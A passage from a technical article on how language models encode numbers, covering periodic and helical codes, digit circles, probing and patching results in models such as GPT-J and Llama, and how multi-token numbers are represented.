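However, the helix does worse than PCA on three tasks. The gap is small for the equation but clear for division and multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J's hidden states contain something useful that the helix misses. On those last two tasks, the polynomial matches or nearly matches the helix, which may mean that they depend more on the size of the numbers.

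### Addition by rotation

On a circle, adding a number means rotating by its angle. To add 47 and 38 on the circle of period 10, the last digits 7 and 8 sit at 252° and 288°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, 47 and 38 sit at 169.2° and 136.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85. The period-10 circle loses the ten carried over from 7 + 8 = 15, but the period-100 circle includes it in the angle, so this method needs no separate carrying step as long as the sum stays below 100.

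Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how GPT-J adds in this way, using a name from earlier research on small networks, the Clock algorithm:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the problem.
3. In layers 14 to 18, the MLPs, the parts of the layers that process each position separately, build the helix for a + b.
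4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 translate this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching supports this account. At some layers, the nine-term formula for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's hidden state better than 27 PCA components did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the MLPs' effect.

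The third step remains partly unexplained. Rotating one angle by another requires products, as in the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use such identities but could not isolate the calculation. They also found that the helix for a + b explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and suggest that Llama, whose MLPs have a different design, uses additional methods.

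In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. These neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a single period. Probes recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Llama uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by taking the part of the hidden state that represents the answer to the month question and copying it into an ordinary addition problem. Llama then output 14.

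The same patch also raised the probability of 114, sometimes above that of 14. This is evidence that the code repeats after 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small. If so, the circles fit 14 and 114 equally well, and nothing else in the patched state rules out 114.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the hidden state so that its positions on the circles matched a different sum, and the answers shifted towards that sum. This worked only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. The circles therefore influence the answer, but at their normal size they may be too weak to override the other contributions to it.

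### Angular resolution

Neighbouring whole numbers are 360/T degrees apart on a circle of period T, so a reading rounds to the right number if its error is less than 180/T degrees.

| Period | Angle between neighbours | Tolerated error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 180° | 90° |
| 5 | 72° | 36° |
| 10 | 36° | 18° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 1.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 0.18° |

On a circle with period T, an angular error of e degrees corresponds to eT/360 units, so the absolute resolution does not depend on the number's size. When T = 10, reading the last digit correctly requires an angular error below 18°, whether the number is 17 or has ten digits. But the circle gives no information about how many full turns the number contains.

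Addition requires more precise angles, because rotation adds the errors of both inputs. If the two errors can be in the same direction, each must stay below 9° on the circle of period 10 and below 0.9° on the circle of period 100.

A straight line has no such tolerance for error. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 that explained 99.7% of the variance, then tried to add numbers by summing their positions on it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The low figure is expected, because even with 99.7% of the variance explained, a typical reading is off by about 1.6 and a sum of two readings by about 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum falls within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time.

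The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100, so together they determine a number only modulo 100. For example, 17, 117 and 4,717 have the same position on all four circles. A circle with a longer period could distinguish them, but a single circle covering all numbers of up to ten digits would need angles accurate to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ degrees.

Several circles together need much less precision. If the circle of period 10 gives the last digit exactly, the circle of period 100 only has to distinguish numbers that end in that digit. These are ten units apart, so the tolerated error rises from 1.8° to 18°. The tolerance is also 18° for a circle of period 1,000 once the residue modulo 100 is known, and it stays the same for each further circle with ten times the period of the last.

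The circle of period 100 alone could identify every two-digit number, and Goodfire calls it an open question why models also have circles with shorter periods. Goodfire suggests that the circles with longer periods are somewhat imprecise, which may explain the shorter ones. The circle of period 2, for example, helps to distinguish 17 from its neighbours 16 and 18. Knowing whether a number is even or odd doubles the tolerated error on the circle of period 100 from 1.8° to 3.6°.

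### Combining a rough size with an exact residue

A size code can replace the circle with the longest period. Suppose a network has the exact residue of a number modulo M and a rough estimate of its size. Numbers with that residue are M apart, so the one nearest the estimate is correct if the estimate is off by less than M/2.

For example, 4,738 has the residue 38 modulo 100. With a size estimate of 4,700, the nearest number ending in 38 is 4,738, which is correct. An estimate of 4,680 is off by 58, more than half of 100, so the nearest match is 4,638 instead. If size estimates are accurate to within 1%, an exact residue modulo 100 is enough to identify numbers up to about 5,000. For longer numbers, neither the estimate nor the residue determines some of the middle digits.

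The two parts also fail in different ways. If the size estimate is too far off, the result is wrong by a multiple of M, but its last digits are still right. If only the residue is wrong, the result is off by a small amount.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) found this combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59. One pathway combines rough values, "a number near 36" and "a number near 60", to get a sum near 92. A second pathway uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, the correct sum. The rough estimate is off by 3, and any error under 5 would still have led to 95.

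The second pathway appears to look up the last digit, like a person who has memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and shows no sign of a rotation. So the rule for combining size and residue can apply however a network computes the residue. The method is limited because it replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and analyses that instead.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already separated the two parts by experiment in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They then removed either the long or the short periods from what the attention layers and MLPs add to the hidden state. Periods up to about 10, including 10 itself, counted as short. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

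| Part of the layers | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors matched the combining rule's predictions. Without the long periods in the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the short periods in attention, the answers were off by less than 6.

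Zhou and colleagues use 15 + 93 = 108 to show how waves of different periods combine. A wave with a period of 520 covers all possible answers and raises the scores of all numbers near 108, though its peak is not exactly there. Shorter waves favour even numbers and numbers ending in 8. The sum of the five strongest waves is highest at 108.

In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs mostly provide the size of the sum and attention mostly provides its residues. This split does not hold in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, where the MLPs also compute the sum on the short-period circles.

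GPT-J's natural mistakes look like failures of the size estimate. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. Answers that were 10 too small were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, which counts against faulty carrying, the cause they first suspected. The scores for possible answers suggest a different cause. They peak at every tenth number, so answers that are off by 10 also score highly, and they are generally higher for smaller numbers.

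Zhou and colleagues found that all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their tests were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of the wrong answers from Google's PaLM 2. They take this as a hint that these closed models also use periodic codes. This is weak evidence, because a model that adds column by column and gets only the tens digit wrong would make the same errors.

Their training experiments give stronger evidence that periodic codes help. GPT-2 small, trained on addition from random starting values, reached 53.95% accuracy. It reached 100% when they gave it the number vectors of a model already trained on text and kept those vectors fixed. These vectors contain the periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The larger GPT-2 XL, trained on addition from scratch, developed no periodic code. It reached 94.44%, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

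### Sinusoidal probes

If a vector combines circles with a size component, a probe that uses waves should be able to read the exact number from it. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* tested such a probe on the vectors that models look up for the tokens 0 to 999, before any layer has processed them. For a vector x, the probe gives every candidate number n a score:

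score(n) = (W_out · s(n)) · (W_in · x)

Here s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies. The probe learns two matrices, one that maps s(n) to 100 values and one that maps the vector x to another 100. The score is the dot product of the two results, and the probe returns the number with the highest score. All candidates share the same matrices, so the probe can also identify numbers that were missing from its training data. It needs this ability because a model has only one vector for the token 42, and testing the probe on that vector is meaningful only if it was left out of training.

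The researchers held out a different twentieth of the numbers in each of 20 rounds. The sinusoidal probe was almost perfect in nearly all models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. In the smallest Llama 3 model, its only errors were on 0, 4, 977 and 999, all near the ends of the range. It consistently did better than probes based on a linear scale, the logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on vectors assigned to the wrong numbers.

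So the looked-up vectors for these numbers can resolve differences of 1, or 0.1% near 999. Much of the imprecision in Zhu and colleagues' linear readings may therefore come from the probe, although they used longer numbers and older models.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong with numbers below 1,000, so a model evidently does not need clean waves in its embeddings to calculate well.

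Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to hidden states at every layer. Their new probe learns the waves themselves:

score(n) = Σ zⱼ · aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼ · n)

Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components. For each wave j, the probe learns the amplitude aⱼ, the phase φⱼ and the frequency fⱼ. Unlike the older probe, it cannot mix several waves into one feature, so a good result is better evidence that the representation is made of waves.

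Both sinusoidal probes identified the exact number more than 90% of the time in most cases. The tests covered six models and numbers in ordinary text, including recipes, medical codes, legal documents and word problems. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers, where information about the number is spread over many more components and mixes with information about the surrounding language.

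In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic problems, but probes trained on arithmetic problems did not work well on ordinary text. Most studies of number representations use only artificial prompts, so their probes may not transfer to ordinary text.

These results are for reading single-token numbers. The same study also used sinusoidal probes to change models' answers and to read multi-token numbers, which are harder to read.

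### Agreement across models and layers

Štefánik and colleagues also compared the looked-up number vectors of eight models, checking for each pair whether numbers with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. The agreement was consistently higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although some Phi models matched the others less closely. The 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were the same in all eight models, but the number 63 is less striking because they chose it as the largest cutoff with perfect agreement.

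The code also stays largely the same across a model's layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer worked well on most others, except the first and last. In all six models, a probe trained on all layers but one read the numbers in the remaining layer with close to 100% accuracy when that layer was an intermediate one. This is mainly because layers only add to the hidden state, so the original representation carries over.

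Shared frequencies alone do not show that models use numbers in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, from current language models to simple word vectors. The peaks even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, because round numbers are common and so the counts rise and fall with the last digit.

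They therefore distinguish between a peak in the Fourier transform and a residue that a linear probe can read, and they prove that the peak does not guarantee a readable residue. For example, suppose a single component encodes each number from 0 to 999 as 5 times its last digit plus B times the number formed by the other digits. If B is 0.03, the numbers form ten separate clusters by last digit, and a linear probe reads the digit almost perfectly. If B is 31, numbers with different last digits alternate along the whole line, and no linear probe gets more than about 11% right. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases.

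This happens in real networks too. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and an LSTM, an older type, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had a higher peak at period 10 than the transformer, but a linear probe could not read any residue from the LSTM's vectors better than chance.

In the transformer, how accurately residues could be read depended on the text around the numbers. Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the residue modulo 10, kappa was 85.4% after normal training. It fell to 28.8% when they swapped the numbers in each document for numbers from other documents, and to chance when they replaced every number with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies the same. The peaks stayed almost identical throughout.

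The base of the number system determines which periods a model learns from arithmetic. Models trained only on six-digit addition in base 10 developed readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the readable residues were modulo 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 there were none. Fu and colleagues explain this by factorization. A residue modulo 10 is equivalent to a pair of residues modulo 2 and 5, so a network can split the problem into two smaller ones. It can't split 16 this way because any two factors of 16 greater than 1 are both even.

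They also tested the looked-up vectors of eight existing models for single-token numbers. The table gives kappa in percent for six of the moduli.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
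| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, and they are almost perfectly readable even in GPT-2. The residue modulo 3 depends on the sum of all digits and is readable in some of the newer models. Only DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, has clearly readable residues modulo 7 and 9.

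A number's vector can contain a residue that a linear probe cannot read. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe for the residue modulo 7 (the remainder after division by 7) does no better than guessing, yet a sinusoidal probe identifies almost every number from the same vectors, and the number determines the residue. The vectors are precise enough, but they do not arrange the numbers by this remainder, which decimal arithmetic rarely requires.

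## A separate code for each decimal digit

A hidden state can also represent a number the way people write it, with a separate component for each decimal digit. In such a digit code, the 4, 7, 3 and 8 of 4,738 each have their own directions in the hidden state. The component for a digit is usually a circle with ten positions, 36° apart.

For the units digit, a digit code is the same as a periodic code, because the units digit is the number modulo 10. The two codes differ from the tens digit onward. The digit code's circle for the tens digit has ten positions, and changing only the units digit doesn't move the point, whereas the periodic code's circle of period 100 has a hundred positions, so adding 1 to the number moves the point by 3.6°.

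| Number | Circle for the tens digit | Circle of period 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 39 | 108° | 140.4° |
| 40 | 144° | 144° |
| 49 | 144° | 176.4° |

The digit code puts 40 and 49 at the same point because they have the same tens digit, and 39 is a full step away, whereas in the periodic code 49 is nine times as far from 40 as 39 is.

### Errors in single digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the addition errors of Llama 3 8B. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a typical wrong answer is 633 or 823 rather than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 15 numbers.

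If the model added numbers using only a code for their overall size, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one. Errors that are multiples of 10 therefore count against a pure size code, but they do not show that the model has a separate code for each digit, because periodic codes and faulty carries can also cause them.

In another test, Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong in 5.8% of pairs that differed in the units, 3.1% of those that differed in the tens and 8.1% of those that differed in the hundreds. Levy and Geva call these rates approximately equal, but with about 4,500 pairs per digit, the differences are too large to be chance. Still, they do not fit a code for overall size. Under such a code, pairs that differ only in the units should be the hardest because they are closest in size,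 yet the model did worst when the hundreds differed.

### The circular digit probe

To look for digits inside the models, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each number. For each digit position they trained a circular probe, a matrix P with two rows that minimizes the sum of

‖P · h − [cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)]‖²

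over 1,800 training numbers. Here d is the digit and b is the base, which is 10 for decimal digits. The probe then converts the angle of the point P · h into a digit:

digit = (b/2π) · atan2(P · h)

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. A number counts as correct only if the probes get all its digits right.

The same method works for any base, so Levy and Geva could check whether base 10 is special. The table shows accuracy on 200 held-out numbers for some bases, averaged over all layers from layer 3 on.

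| Base | Digits needed for 1,999 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% |
| 13 | 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the best layer, the base-10 probes reached 96% accuracy in Llama and 100% in Mistral. Smaller bases are at a disadvantage because more digits have to be right, but base 13 needs fewer digits than base 10 and still fails. The result is more surprising for Llama because every number below 1,000 is a single token in its input, so the digits are never separate. Llama's probes, trained only on numerals, also reached up to 68.6% accuracy on the words "zero" to "fifty".

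In base 2,000, the whole number is a single digit on a circle of 2,000 positions, and the probe identifies fewer than 1% of the numbers correctly. This is weak evidence about whether the hidden state contains the exact value, because the angle would have to be accurate to within 0.09°. The sinusoidal probes in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* identified almost every number below 1,000 in Llama 3 models.

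The success in base 10 does not prove a digit code either, because the same probe can read a periodic code. Suppose the hidden state contains only a circle of period 100, and the probe for the tens digit rotates it back by 16.2°. The numbers 40 to 49 then fall between 127.8° and 160.2°, all within 18° of 144°, the position of the digit 4. The probe gets every tens digit right, but 40 and 49 are only 1.8° from the boundary with the next digit, compared with 18° on a true digit circle. If the periodic code were noisy, errors in the tens digit would mostly affect numbers ending in 0 or 9. Levy and Geva do not report accuracy by last digit, which could distinguish the two codes.

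The result for base 5 suggests that the hidden states contain more than separate decimal digits. The second-to-last base-5 digit is 1 for the numbers 30 to 34, 2 for 35 to 39, 3 for 40 to 44 and 4 for 45 to 49, so it depends on the tens and units digits jointly. If the hidden state held each decimal digit only in its own component, the matrix P could only add a contribution from the units to one from the tens. That cannot work for all numbers, because the direction of the step between neighboring positions on the base-5 circle changes with the tens digit. Yet the probes recover all the base-5 digits for most numbers, and for 98% of them in Mistral's best layer. The hidden states must therefore also contain components that combine digits, such as a circle of period 25.

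Circular probes also work on the results of calculations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) examined three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B, at the equals sign just before the answer. In the last layers, a circular probe read the hundreds digit of the model's answer with about 92% accuracy. A small neural network with 512 intermediate units did no better, and a linear probe failed.

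Sun and colleagues chose the problems so that the model got half of them wrong. Probes for the correct digit still reached over 90% accuracy, so they read the correct digit in at least about 80% of the cases where the model wrote a wrong one. The probes may compute part of the answer themselves by refining partial information about the result. They do not seem to do the whole addition, because they fail in early layers, where other probes can already read the digits of both inputs.

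### Changing one digit

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles by giving it problems such as 375 + 0 and changing the number's hidden state at layer 3. They reversed the hidden state's component along the two directions of a digit's probe, which moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, five steps away. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should therefore change the answer to 325.

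The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases when the hundreds digit was changed, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Between 47% and 50% of answers missed by no more than about one step of the changed digit. Random replacement would give the exact number in 0.1% of cases, and an intervention along a linear size direction did so in less than 1%.

For the hundreds digit, the standard for a close answer allows an error of about 100, so a random number below 1,000 would meet it about a fifth of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for the units digit. The 50% result for the units digit is therefore stronger evidence than the 47% result for the hundreds digit.

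The intervention also had to be strong. Levy and Geva enlarged the reversed component by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that the model may hold the number in several codes and that a larger component would get more weight. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of ten.

This intervention would have much the same effect on a periodic code. Half a turn on the circle of period 100 adds 50, which also changes the tens digit by five and leaves the units digit unchanged. If the model also has a circle of period 20, adding 50 requires half a turn there too. An intervention that misses this second circle leaves the two circles encoding inconsistent values, which might explain some of the failures. Levy and Geva suggest that other representations of the number may exist, or that some information leaves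 the number's position before layer 3.

### Resistance to noise

Levy and Geva argue that models may learn digit codes because these codes resist noise. If a model represents 120 on a value scale, 1% noise from a calculation may turn it into 121. The same error is too small to change any digit when each digit is represented on its own circle.

The example uses 1% to mean both a share of the number's value and a share of a circle. A fairer comparison gives both codes the same space and the same noise. Suppose the vectors for 0 to 999 may lie at most a distance R from their centre. If they are evenly spaced along a straight line of length 2R, the tolerated error is R/999, or about 0.001R. A digit code can use three circles at right angles to each other, each with a radius of R/√3. A digit then changes only if the error reaches sin(18°) · R/√3, or about 0.18R, which is almost 180 times the error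 tolerated on the line.

The advantage grows with the length of the number, so it is much larger for long numbers than in the example of 120. With ten digits, each circle has a radius of R/√10 and tolerates an error of about 0.1R, while the line tolerates only about 10⁻¹⁰ R.

A wide margin doesn't remove noise, however. Levy and Geva write that the model can correct the number after an operation, but this requires a later layer to move the point back to the nearest of the ten positions, and they did not test whether one does. Without this correction, errors would add up over successive operations. When errors do occur in a digit code, they can also be far larger. One wrong step on the hundreds circle turns 120 into 220, whereas one wrong step on the value scale would give 121.

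### What a digit code predicts for long numbers

Absolute resolution in a digit code, as on the circles of a periodic code, does not depend on the size of the number. But the chance of reading the whole number correctly falls as numbers get longer, because more digits have to be right. If errors in the four digits are independent, the 91% for Llama implies that each digit is right about 98% of the time. At that rate, a probe would read about 79% of ten-digit numbers without error.

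Each digit needs two directions of its own, so ten digits would take up only 20 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. Keeping track of each digit's place value is harder, because a code with one circle per place value has to move every digit to a different circle each time the model reads another digit. For example, the 7 is the tens digit in 473 but becomes the hundreds digit in 4738. Digits on the wrong circles could cause misaligned sums like those of GPT-5.

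Levy and Geva's probes hardly test this part of the prediction, because their numbers have at most four digits and Llama's tokenizer splits them into only one or two tokens.

### Separate circuits for the digits of a sum

Patching by Zhu and colleagues showed that Mistral-7B adds four-digit numbers digit by digit, but Mistral also reads each digit as a separate token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in models that read and write a three-digit number as one token. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carrying or borrowing, and scored each MLP neuron by how strongly its activation depends on the digits in a given column. They defined each column's circuit as the neurons that scored highest for that column.

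They then patched one circuit at a time. For 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units circuit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the intended number, using the score threshold that worked best in each case.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
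|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates are mostly higher than those for the digit flips, perhaps because the patches use activations from a real calculation. Among the answers that combine digits from the two results, the intended one always gained the most probability. This is better evidence for separate digit codes than the probes give, though the effect is weak in Llama 3 70B, the largest model. The circuits are also large, with about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of them.

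When Baeumel and colleagues patched the tens circuit in Llama 3 8B during addition, the original answer lost 57 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 23 of these, other combinations of digits from the two results gained 8, and the remaining 26 went to answers that don't combine digits from the two results. A periodic code could produce such answers, because patching a circle of period 100 also brings in the units of the other result, which can push the tens digit one step too far.

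Another test with Llama 3 8B included carries. Patching the units circuit with activations from 347 + 415 = 762 mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit but no carry into the tens. The answer with the carry, 582, gained much less, so the model seems to compute carries separately from the digits. Baeumel and colleagues did not study multiplication or numbers with more than three digits.

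In single neurons, the tens digit appears to have a less distinct code than the units digit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) covers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B. For every units digit, at least one neuron contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in that digit. The neurons for the tens digit had noisier patterns, and one of them picked out sums with the tens digits 3 and 4 about equally well. The tens-digit neurons may approximate the size of the sum instead of computing its tens digit.

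### Decimal addition with months and hours

The patching by Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with ordinary decimal addition. If the model instead moved around a circle of twelve months, that circle should be present at the last token in layer 18, where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. A probe found the circle at the token that names the month, but at the last token the circle appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

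Switching off the 28 neurons that do the adding cut Llama's accuracy in ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86%.

These neurons are better evidence for a periodic code than for a strict digit code, because some have periods of 20 and 50, which match no decimal digit. The two neurons with period 2 sharpen the model's answer. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

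Llama also computed many sums correctly but then failed to convert them into the right month. One example is the question of which month comes twenty months after October, where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Feucht and colleagues took questions of this kind that Llama got wrong and again patched the result into an addition problem. The model then wrote the correct sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases it had represented the number exactly.

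### Digits in newer models

Bolton and colleagues found 3,542 wrong tens digits in Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication answers, and 92.7% of them had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit. Random errors would match in 44.4% of cases. If the model represented each digit only as one of ten positions on a circle, the most likely error would be one step, which changes the parity. The result suggests that the model represents parity separately from the rest of the digit's value, as a code with periods 2 and 5 would. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. These results come only from written answers, so the effect could also arise during the calculation.

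Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, changed two digits of a result independently in Gemma 4 12B, which writes one digit per token. They found 22 directions in the model's hidden state, just before it began its answer, that largely determine a result between 0 and 99. Nine of them control the digit the model is about to write, and the other 13 mainly affect the next one. When they set the nine directions to values from a calculation with the result 52 and the 13 to values from one with the result 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of such cases.

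The 13 directions contain information about the whole number as well as its units digit, so they are not a strict digit code. They are not mainly a periodic code either, because the 11 directions closest to the periodic code reproduced only 23% of the full effect on the answer in Gemma 4 12B, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The periodic code that explains much of Llama's addition may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models represent numbers.

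## What one internal vector keeps of a number that spans several tokens

Llama 3 splits the 12-digit number 482917305668 into four tokens: 482, 917, 305 and 668. The vector it looks up for the last token represents only 668. Information about the other nine digits can reach the hidden state at that position only through attention.

A single vector would have enough room for a whole multi-token number, because a digit code needs only two directions per digit. Most experiments on number representations use single-token numbers, so they don't test whether the model uses that room.

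### Reading the earlier groups at the last token

Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of a multi-token number Llama 3.2 1B keeps in a single hidden state. They took BBC news articles published after the model's training cutoff and replaced the numbers in them with numbers two to six tokens long, ranging from 10³ to 10¹⁸. They then trained sinusoidal probes to read every three-digit group of a number from the hidden state at its last token alone.

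The probe for the group before the last was right 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers with more than three tokens (a billion or more), and it was close to zero for the fifth group before the last. In the example, a probe at 668 should almost always recover 305, but 482 is in the range where its readings become unreliable.

This measure counts only exact matches. A probe that read 481 or 483 instead of 482 every time would score zero, so the result does not show whether the hidden state contains approximate values for the distant groups. The text was also unusual, because news articles rarely contain 18-digit numbers.

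### Why a general-purpose tool finds less

Štefánik and colleagues repeated the test with TunedLens, a tool for examining hidden states of any kind. For each layer, TunedLens learns a simple transformation that stands in for all the later layers. The model's own output step then turns the transformed hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens, which should roughly match the model's final scores.

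TunedLens recovered the earlier groups of a number much less well than the sinusoidal probes did, likely in part because it is trained to predict what the model will write next. After 482917305668 in a news article, this is probably a word such as "people", so the transformation doesn't need to preserve 305. TunedLens also has to express everything in the format of the model's output vectors, whereas a sinusoidal probe learns where in the hidden state the waves for a particular group are.

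At least for the nearest group, one method thus recovers almost nothing from the hidden states, while another recovers the value almost perfectly. The sinusoidal probes' low scores for distant groups are also only lower bounds on what the hidden states contain, because the model might store those groups in a format that changes with the length of the number, which a single probe would read badly. Only six-token numbers have a fifth group before the last, so the probe for that group may also have had fewer examples to learn from.

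With TunedLens, Štefánik and colleagues could also recover earlier words from later ones, choosing among 1,000 fairly common tokens to match the 1,000 possible values of a three-digit group. Some of the copying therefore seems to happen for tokens in general and to be unrelated to assembling numbers. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the copying is more accurate for numbers, but they read the words with TunedLens and the numbers with sinusoidal probes, so part of the difference may come from the tools.

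For many words that span several tokens, the vector at the last token loses information about the earlier ones. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the tokens up to three positions back. Llama-2 splits "northeastern" into four pieces, none of which means anything close to the whole word. At the last token of such words, and of names like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first layers, even for the last token itself, but it did not fall this way at other tokens.

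Their explanation is that the model replaces the pieces with the meaning of the whole. This works for a word because the model can learn its meaning as a unit. It can't learn an arbitrary 12-digit number this way, because the number's value depends on every digit and the model has probably never seen it.

### Information that is present but too faint to use

In a strict mathematical sense, the last token's vector loses no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, except at rare settings of the network's weights. Random starting weights avoid these settings with probability one, and ordinary training does not lead to them. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

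Changing 482 to 483 therefore changes the hidden state at 668. But the theorem sets no useful minimum on the size of that change, and arithmetic depends on whether later layers can distinguish the two states. A difference of one part in a million is useless if those layers respond only to much larger ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt, but it needs the hidden states at all positions. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. They write that recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

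### Residues of numbers up to 999,999

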